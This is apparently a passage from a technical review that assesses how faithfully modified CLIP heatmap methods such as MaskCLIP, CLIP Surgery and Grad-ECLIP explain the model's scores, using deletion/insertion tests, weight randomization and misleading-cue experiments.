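The first encoder is plausible. The Waterbirds dataset pastes pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, and models often misclassify waterbirds shown on land. ViT-L/14 had an accuracy of 47.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues identified the attention heads that respond to locations and replaced their direct contributions with averages, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so part of the gain may have little to do with locations.

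CLIP evidently relied on the background to choose between the two kinds of bird. A map for "waterbird" that outlined the bird would localize it well but would not show why CLIP made those mistakes.

On more ordinary photographs, the regions that contribute to the score seem to match the object more often. Gandelsman and colleagues used their contribution maps to separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet pictures and reached 54.5 mIoU, compared with 43.8 for raw attention and 47.5 for the best earlier explanation method they tested. This gives some support to the case for modified maps, because if most of the score for "dog" usually comes from the dog, a map that finds the dog will often show roughly where the score comes from.

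Hajimiri and colleagues tried to extract information from the class token to improve segmentation, but found almost no effect. They may have had less success because they worked with scenes of many objects and labels, while ImageNet pictures usually have one main subject.

### How the methods depart from the formula

All the methods below use CLIP's trained values and output projection. The table shows the weight each one puts on a value in place of the class token's attention $a_{0i}$, and what it adds. The first row is the map of Gandelsman and colleagues, which keeps $a_{0i}$.

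| Map | Weight on each value | Values behind the cell for patch $i$ | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions | $a_{0i}$ | Its own, from all blocks | None |
| Grad-ECLIP | $q_0\cdot k_i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Its own, from the last block | None |
| MaskCLIP | 1 | Its own, from the last block | The patch's residual and feed-forward output |
| CLIP Surgery | Value-value attention | All patches', from the last six blocks | The patch's input to block 7 |
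| GEM | Attention between refined queries, keys and values | All patches', from the last four blocks | The patch's input to block 9 |
| SCLIP | Query-query plus key-key attention | All patches', from the last block | The patch's residual and feed-forward output |
| NACLIP | Key-key attention with a bonus for nearby patches | All patches', from the last block | None |
| ClearCLIP | Query-query attention | All patches', from the last block | None |

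MaskCLIP drops the attention weight and otherwise stays close to the formula, especially for ResNets, where it adds no other terms. The self-self methods change what each cell of the map means. The cell for patch $i$ shows what the patch receives from other patches, whereas in equation (64) it shows what the patch contributes to the class token. A featureless patch in the middle of a dog can therefore become bright because its neighbours show fur, even if it contributed nothing to the class token.

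Patch maps also discard vector length, because equation (9) divides each patch's output by its own length. Equation (64) divides all the contributions by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes. A short vector that points toward "dog" therefore looks as bright in a patch map as a long one pointing the same way, although it would add less to the score.

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP to explain the score, but it also changes the computation. They found that softmax weights made the maps extremely sparse, so they replaced the weights with the rescaled products in the table. They also run the attention layer with a single head instead of twelve, because the separate heads highlighted parts of the surroundings. Using a single head may have caused some of the sparseness, since merging the twelve heads makes the scores before the softmax $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$ times larger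 where all the heads agree. If some of CLIP's heads do use the surroundings, a map that leaves the surroundings out looks cleaner but describes the original score less accurately.

### The objections of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues object to similarity maps, including those of MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery, because "the attended features are not necessarily used in the final prediction". This is true of the patches' residual and feed-forward outputs in the last block, which cannot affect the score, but only partly true of the values, which the class token uses to an extent the map doesn't show.

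They also argue that changing CLIP's architecture makes the explanation less interpretable, even with frozen weights. They put CLIP Surgery in the same category as its predecessor, which trained new projection layers. Li and colleagues distinguish the two methods because only the earlier one learned from extra data. That distinction affects where the information comes from, but it matters less for explaining the original model's score, because new attention weights can change a map as much as new parameters can.

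An unchanged output also doesn't settle whether the modified map explains the original score, since nothing in the second path could have changed that output. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) presents X-Shift, an attack that alters an image so that CLIP's heatmap for "bench", for instance, moves to the wall, while the image vector and the predictions stay almost the same. Because the attack searches for such images, its success is little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

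The risk is greatest when researchers use the maps to draw conclusions about the model. For each captioned image, Li and colleagues made a map using the text token that best matched the class token. The maps highlighted only some of the objects, so the researchers inferred that CLIP learns only part of each image's context. They reasoned that training picks the best-matching text token, but CLIP's training always takes the text vector from the end token, which can summarize the whole caption. The partial maps could therefore result from the choice of token or from the second path.

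### What earlier layers have already mixed

Every map based on the last layer, even one that follows equation (64) exactly, can also credit the wrong squares of the image. The equation assigns contributions to tokens, but by the last block each token also contains information from other squares. Suppose that in the second encoder, 0.4 of the dog token's similarity of 1.0 came from details that earlier blocks had copied from the grass. The grass squares would then account for $0.8\times0.4+0.06=0.38$ of the total of 0.86, or 44% instead of 7%.

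Outlier tokens are an extreme case because they receive a lot of attention but carry little information about their own image patch. A contribution map can therefore be bright on a patch of empty sky even if the sky itself did not affect the score.

Gandelsman and colleagues add up the contributions from earlier layers, but the sum still covers only direct effects, so it doesn't trace a score back to pixels. Doing that requires following information from layer to layer or changing the pixels themselves.

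### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that CLIP's weights contain local information, that a map shows what CLIP could recognize in each part of the image, and that a map shows why the image got its score.

If a method uses only CLIP, good segmentation is enough to support the claim that CLIP encodes local information. MaskCLIP, CLIP Surgery, SCLIP, GEM, NACLIP and ClearCLIP all provide this evidence, and SCLIP does so even with random projection matrices.

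A map shows what CLIP could recognize in each place only if it describes something the original model can do with the content there. MaskCLIP's ResNet version comes closest to meeting this condition. The vector $F(v_i)$ in equation (15) is exactly the image vector that CLIP would output if its pooling attended only to position $i$. Zhou and colleagues therefore have a clear basis for reading their map as what CLIP could recognize in each place, at least for ResNets. The corresponding test in a transformer would be to force the class token to attend to a single patch in the last block and then compute the ordinary score.

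SCLIP, NACLIP and ClearCLIP support a similar claim about regions, since they pick the right label from many after averaging over similar or nearby patches. They can't show that an individual patch was recognizable without the others. The heatmap tests in CLIP Surgery and GEM show where a label fits best when the object is present. They are weaker evidence about whether CLIP would recognize the object at all, because a rescaled heatmap has a bright spot even when the object is absent. The GEM paper accordingly describes its results as localization.

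Localization cannot establish why an image got its score. Li and colleagues evaluate CLIP Surgery as an explanation with mIoU and mean score contrast, neither of which involves $s(I,t)$. Zhao and colleagues report localization results but decline to treat them as a measure of faithfulness. Contribution maps partly explain the score, since their terms come from the score itself, but they cover only direct effects. Researchers can test whether a modified map explains the original score by changing the regions it highlights and measuring what happens to that score.

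## What faithfulness tests show about modified maps

Researchers have tested MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery by removing the regions their maps highlight and checking whether the original CLIP changes its answer. On ImageNet, their maps predict what CLIP depends on more accurately than its raw attention does, but less accurately than a map based on the gradient of the score. There seem to be no such results for GEM, SCLIP or ClearCLIP.

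### Deleting and inserting pixels

Zhao and colleagues report the most complete results. They introduced Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and extended the work in 2025. Their comparison with MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery is not neutral, because Grad-ECLIP is their own method.

They used ViT-B/16 and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they computed a map for the correct label and ranked the pixels by brightness. Deletion replaces the brightest pixels with random values, while insertion starts from a blank image and adds the brightest pixels. Each of the $K=100$ steps changes 0.5% of the pixels, about the area of one patch, so each test ends halfway through the image. After every step, CLIP classifies the result among 1,000 labels. If $I_{-k}$ is the image after $k$ deletions and $I_{+k}$ the image after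 $k$ insertions, the two scores are

$$D=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}(I_{-k}),\qquad E=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}(I_{+k}) \tag{66}$$

A faithful map should have a low $D$ and a high $E$, and $E-D$ combines the two.

The accuracies in these tests must have been measured on the original CLIP, even though Grad-ECLIP computes its maps with a single attention head in the last layer. In *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, Cui and Fan (2026) found that a CLIP altered in this way classifies only 2.22% of ImageNet-V2 images correctly, compared with 55.90% for the original. The altered model could not have produced the average accuracies of 25% to 41% in the deletion test.

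The table shows the results in percent, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns measure localization on the ImageNet-S validation set by overlap with the object's outline and by how often the brightest point lies on the object. GAME combines attention with gradients, and M2IB limits how much information passes through a layer.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Overlap | Brightest point |
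|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 24.6 | 38.4 | 13.7 (1) | 28.7 (2) | 89.0 (1) |
| CLIP Surgery | 31.2 | 38.3 | 7.0 (2) | 34.7 (1) | 57.6 (2) |
| MaskCLIP | 28.5 | 33.4 | 4.9 (3) | 24.8 (3) | 40.4 (4) |
| GAME | 33.6 | 36.1 | 2.5 (4) | 8.9 (6) | 47.1 (3) |
| M2IB | 36.3 | 33.5 | −2.8 (5) | 14.7 (4) | 26.4 (5) |
| Grad-CAM | 34.2 | 26.8 | −7.4 (6) | 12.5 (5) | 18.5 (6) |
| Attention rollout | 40.8 | 28.0 | −12.8 (7) | 1.1 (7) | 13.8 (7) |
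| Raw attention | 38.3 | 24.9 | −13.4 (8) | 0.1 (8) | 12.2 (8) |

On these images, which usually have one main subject, maps that localize well also tend to be faithful. Ranking the methods by how often a map's brightest point falls on the object gives the same order as ranking them by faithfulness, except that MaskCLIP and GAME swap places. But although CLIP Surgery's maps overlap best with the objects, its insertion score exceeds its deletion score by only about half as much as Grad-ECLIP's does.

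Even a random ranking would probably have a negative difference, because deleted images always keep at least half of their pixels and inserted images never show more than half. A negative difference therefore does not mean that a map is worse than chance. The comparison includes no random ranking. It also leaves out CLIP's unmodified patch map, so it cannot show whether the changes to the encoder made the map more faithful or only better at localization.

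### Good insertion, poor deletion

CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but is worse than MaskCLIP on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its maps, which give nearly the same high value to the whole object. The first pixels deleted are therefore often not the most important ones, whereas insertion still begins on the object.

CLIP's reliance on the background would produce the same pattern. Suppose CLIP recognizes a waterbird when either the bird or the water is visible, and the bird, water and sky each fill a third of the image. One map ranks them bird, water, sky, and another ranks them bird, sky, water. Inserting the bird is enough for a correct answer, so both maps get a perfect insertion score. In deletion, CLIP fails after two steps with the first map and after three with the second. A map that finds the object but misses the context can therefore do well on insertion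 and badly on deletion.

Deleting everything inside the object's annotated outline could help separate these explanations. If CLIP still often gave the right label, the context would matter. If it rarely did, flat values would more likely explain the poor deletion score. It would help to cover the object with a shape that does not follow its outline, since the outline can reveal what is missing.

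### Captions instead of labels

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on COCO, where CLIP finds the right photograph for a caption or the right caption for a photograph. The figures are the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points, for the top match.

| Map | Finding the photograph | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| MaskCLIP | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | −3.7 | −6.1 |

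Here the order of the two modified maps reverses. Of the eight methods, CLIP Surgery ranks fifth at finding the photograph and seventh at finding the caption, where its deletion score is the worst of all. Its good result on ImageNet labels evidently does not carry over to captions, which can describe several objects and what they are doing.

Zhao and colleagues report significance tests for these comparisons, but the tests pair the two curves step by step rather than image by image. Neighbouring steps use nearly the same pixels, so the p-values do not measure how much the results would vary with other images.

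### The same values, used in another way

Like MaskCLIP, Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weights scores each patch by its own value from the last attention layer, without weighting it by the class token's attention. Grad-ECLIP multiplies the value by the gradient of CLIP's score, while MaskCLIP adds the residual connection and the feed-forward output and then normalizes the length of the result.

On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP without its spatial weights has an insertion–deletion difference of 11.8 points, more than twice MaskCLIP's 4.9. Adding the weights increases the difference by only 1.9 points. This suggests that MaskCLIP loses more faithfulness in the steps after attention than by ignoring where the class token attends. On COCO, however, Grad-ECLIP without the weights does worse than MaskCLIP on both tasks, so its advantage there depends on the weights.

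Even on ImageNet, whether the weights help depends on the test. Cui and Fan ran deletion and insertion on 1,000 ImageNet images in ten larger steps. The curves differed by an average of 21.5 points without the weights and 15.9 with them, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite order.

Using more layers may also make a map less faithful. When Zhao and colleagues combined Grad-ECLIP maps from the last four layers instead of using only the last, the difference for finding photographs fell from 3.3 points to −4.4. CLIP Surgery adds up six blocks, which may partly explain its weak results on COCO. Running it with value-value attention in only the last block would test that.

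### Maps from a model that no longer works

Cui and Fan object that Grad-ECLIP explains the altered single-head model rather than CLIP itself. In one of their examples, the original CLIP scores the two matching image-text pairs 29.1 and 35.1 and the mismatched pairs 16.3 and 14.1. The altered model gives its highest score, 22.5, to a mismatched pair, but its maps still look convincing. They argue that an explanation should come from the original model, or at least from a substitute that behaves much like it.

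The objection also applies to CLIP Surgery, whose second path reuses CLIP's weights in a different computation. But it does not invalidate the deletion results. If removing the regions a map highlights lowers the original CLIP's accuracy unusually fast, then CLIP depends on something in those regions, however the map was computed. Without such a test, an altered model gives no reason to trust the map.

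Cui and Fan also have a stake in this, because they develop attention-based explanation methods and began the study after reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their work with Grad-ECLIP.

### Later comparisons

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports better scores for a method called CCI than for Grad-ECLIP. CCI groups the patches into clusters, blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer, and measures how far the original score falls. On ImageNet, CCI scores 18.1 on deletion and 41.8 on insertion. For top-five image retrieval on COCO, its deletion score is 10.6, compared with 26.7 for Grad-ECLIP.

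CCI has an advantage in these tests because it finds important regions by hiding them from the model. Its large lead still shows that the modified maps miss much of what can be learned about how CLIP depends on each region. The study does not independently confirm the results for MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery. Agarwal and colleagues probably copied those figures from Zhao and colleagues, since the two sets match to within rounding.

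Another perturbation study, *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024), includes no modified maps. It tests a method that uses the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. The comparison includes the contribution maps of Gandelsman and colleagues, under the name TextSpan, but omits MaskCLIP, CLIP Surgery and GEM, even though Bousselham also led the work on GEM.

The test erased up to 90% of each ImageNet image, starting with either the most or the least important regions. With OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, average accuracy was 14.0% for LeGrad and 14.3% for TextSpan when the most important regions were erased first, and 52.3% and 52.8% when the least important were. Maps that are almost equally faithful can still differ fivefold in localization, as these two did on OpenImages, where LeGrad scored 48.4 and TextSpan 9.4.

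The 0.5 threshold in the OpenImages test probably explains part of that gap, because it penalizes maps with a few very bright patches. In an ImageNet test that does not depend on a single threshold, TextSpan had an average precision of 81.4, close to LeGrad's 82.5.

In SigLIP, the rankings separate further. Grad-CAM came second of six methods in localization, but fifth when the most important regions went first.

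*LeGrad* (2025, supplement to the later conference version) reports that every method tested on SigLIP highlighted the same background regions whatever the text. It removes these regions by computing a map for "a photo of" and, wherever that map exceeds 0.8, setting every other map to zero. As with feature surgery, the resulting maps can show more clearly what distinguishes one text from another, but hide regions that contribute to all the scores.

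### Unnatural images

Deleting parts of an image produces images unlike those CLIP was trained on. If accuracy falls when noise covers a dog, CLIP may have relied on the dog, or the noise may have disrupted its processing of the rest of the image. Agarwal and colleagues criticize explanation methods that cover regions with black patches, noise or blur because the results depend on which replacement is used. Their own method blocks attention instead, but they still evaluate it with noisy pixels.

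Retraining the model on images with regions deleted would make such images familiar to it. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) rejects this because it takes too much computation. Retraining would also produce a different model, so it could show which regions contain useful information but not which ones the original CLIP uses. The paper instead keeps only the regions that a map marks as important and measures how much the original score drops.

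RISE, which builds its maps by covering random parts of the image, had the second-smallest drop in that test on ImageNet with ViT-B/32. Zhao and colleagues had called it the worst method for interpreting CLIP, based on how its maps looked. These results are a reason not to judge faithfulness by how clean a map looks, although Li and colleagues think the cleaner maps of CLIP Surgery make the model more credible.

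Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce the problem by keeping most of the image visible. They cover random sets of patches and words and look for importance values that predict the resulting scores. With the text intact, and leaving out their terms for pairs of patches, the error to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\Big(s(I_R,t)-e_0-\sum_{i\in R}e_i\Big)^2\Big] \tag{67}$$

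where $R$ is the random set of visible patches, $I_R$ the partly covered image, $e_i$ the importance of patch $i$ and $e_0$ a constant. Each patch stays visible with probability $p$, and a $p$ above 0.5 favours fuller images.

The same error could serve as a test of modified maps. One would set $e_i=b\,M_i(t)$, fit only $b$ and $e_0$, and compare the error with the error after shuffling the map's values across patches. This would also test whether the sizes of the values are informative, whereas deletion curves use only the order of the patches. The pair terms matter where either of two cues is enough for CLIP, because a sum of separate patch values cannot describe that exactly.

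*From What to How* (2025) alters CLIP's internal activity instead of the image's pixels. It breaks that activity into learned components, sets the ten most relevant to zero, and measures how much the similarity with the text falls. This test reveals more about what CLIP recognizes than about which parts of the image it uses. A patch map assigns no importance to these components, so the test does not apply to it directly.

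To compare the maps directly, one could use ViT-B/16 and rank the patches of each annotated ImageNet-S image by each modified map, the unmodified patch map, the reverse of that map, the contribution map, and a random order. The original encoder would then process the image with the top patches blurred, replaced with noise, or left out as tokens. Recording both the label's score and its lead over the best rival label would separately test whether those patches support the label and whether they favor it over the rival. If a ranking performed well under all three kinds of removal, the result would be hard to attribute to unnatural images.

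### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of a trained model should change when the model's weights do. The usual test replaces the weights with random values, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compares each new map with the original. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs this test on a vision transformer and measures similarity by rank correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map must pass the test to count as an explanation, but that passing is not enough.

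No weight-randomization results seem to exist for modified CLIP maps. All the maps would probably pass the standard test, because randomizing the value and output projections in the last block would destroy the match between patch features and text. Randomizing one part of the block at a time would be more informative, because the score depends on the query, key, value and output projections and on the feed-forward network, while most modified maps leave out some of these.

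| Map | Parts of the last block that the map does not use |
|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | Query and key projections |
| CLIP Surgery | Query and key projections, feed-forward network |
| SCLIP | None |
| GEM | Feed-forward network |
| NACLIP | Query projection, feed-forward network |
| ClearCLIP | Key projection, feed-forward network |

We can predict without an experiment that randomizing the last block's query and key projections would change where the class token attends, and therefore CLIP's score, but would leave MaskCLIP's map exactly the same. CLIP Surgery's map for a single text would also stay the same. With a list of labels, it could change slightly because feature surgery weights the labels by their match with the class token.

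SCLIP uses both the query and key projections, but it segments nearly as well when a random matrix replaces them, so its map would probably change little too.

The modified maps can still be useful as explanations, because much of the score depends on earlier layers and on the values, which the maps use. But they cannot reveal a change in CLIP's behaviour that comes only from the class token's attention in the last block.

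A related check randomizes the training data. For CLIP, this would mean training one copy on correct captions and another on shuffled ones. If the second copy's maps still outlined objects, they would reflect visual structure rather than anything CLIP had learned about words. This would be expensive at CLIP's scale, but a small model would be enough to test the idea.

### Images with a misleading cue

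The clearest test uses images where the experimenter knows what misled the model. Misleading text is a good example, since *gScoreCAM* (2022) notes that CLIP's neurons respond to text in images. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, CLIP chose the written word over the pictured object in about half of cases.

When an image shows an object with a different word written on it, a modified map might highlight the writing if the prompt is the written word and the object if the prompt is the object's name. Both maps could be correct about local content without showing whether the writing or the object determined CLIP's answer. To test faithfulness, one could subtract the map for the object's name from the map for the written word, then cover the writing and the object in turn. If the difference map is faithful, the region it marks as more important should be the one that changes CLIP's choice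 when covered.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often backgrounds mislead CLIP. They compared CCI's maps for the predicted label with outlines of the objects and counted an error as background-driven when the map overlapped mainly with the background. On ImageNet, 9.1% of the errors were background-driven. The share rose to 15.6% when they used an image generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of setting, and to 33.9% when they also made the objects smaller.

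These percentages depend on CCI being right about each image. They also cover only errors, although CLIP can use the background to reach a correct answer. In one example, it recognizes a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it.

Even so, they show why averages can hide a map's failures. If the background causes only about one error in eleven, a map that always outlines the object will look right most of the time. Researchers need to test such a map on images where the background is known to affect the prediction.

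The Waterbirds images, which combine birds with different backgrounds, would suit a faithfulness test. Keeping the bird fixed and changing the background shows how much the background affects CLIP's preference for "waterbird" over "landbird". A faithful map of that preference should become brighter on the background as the effect grows. A map that kept outlining the bird even when a new background reversed the preference would fail the test.

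A simpler control is to compute the heatmap for a blank image. *Detect Before You Leap* found that Grad-CAM maps computed for a particular text could show prominent but meaningless hotspots on blank and unrelated images. Modified heatmaps need the same check, before and after rescaling.

### Using maps to audit a model

The examples closest to real audits mostly use other kinds of map. Agarwal and colleagues show MaskCLIP, Grad-ECLIP and CCI maps side by side for CLIP's errors on ImageNet. In one image that CLIP misclassified as "croquet ball", CCI highlights a grassy field. They report that the other methods often highlight scattered, irrelevant regions, but they do not count how often MaskCLIP highlights the object when the background caused the error.

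Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP on a chest X-ray with a written description. The map for the original CLIP covered a whole lobe of the lung, while the map for a version fine-tuned on X-rays highlighted the abnormal area. This difference between a general and a specialized model is plausible, but it is a single example, and a map that matches the location of a disease does not prove that the score depends on that area.

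Thirty-four participants also took part in a test of whether Grad-ECLIP maps help people predict CLIP's behaviour. They guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image, and were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. Participants always saw the images with maps second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Repeating the study with MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery maps, in random order, would show whether modified maps help people too.

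An auditor of a medical model could cover the abnormal area of each X-ray with healthy tissue and, in a separate test, alter an area of the same size elsewhere, such as a hospital marker or the edge of the image. If a modified map highlighted the abnormal area but only altering the marker changed the model's score, the map would give a doctor false confidence in the model.
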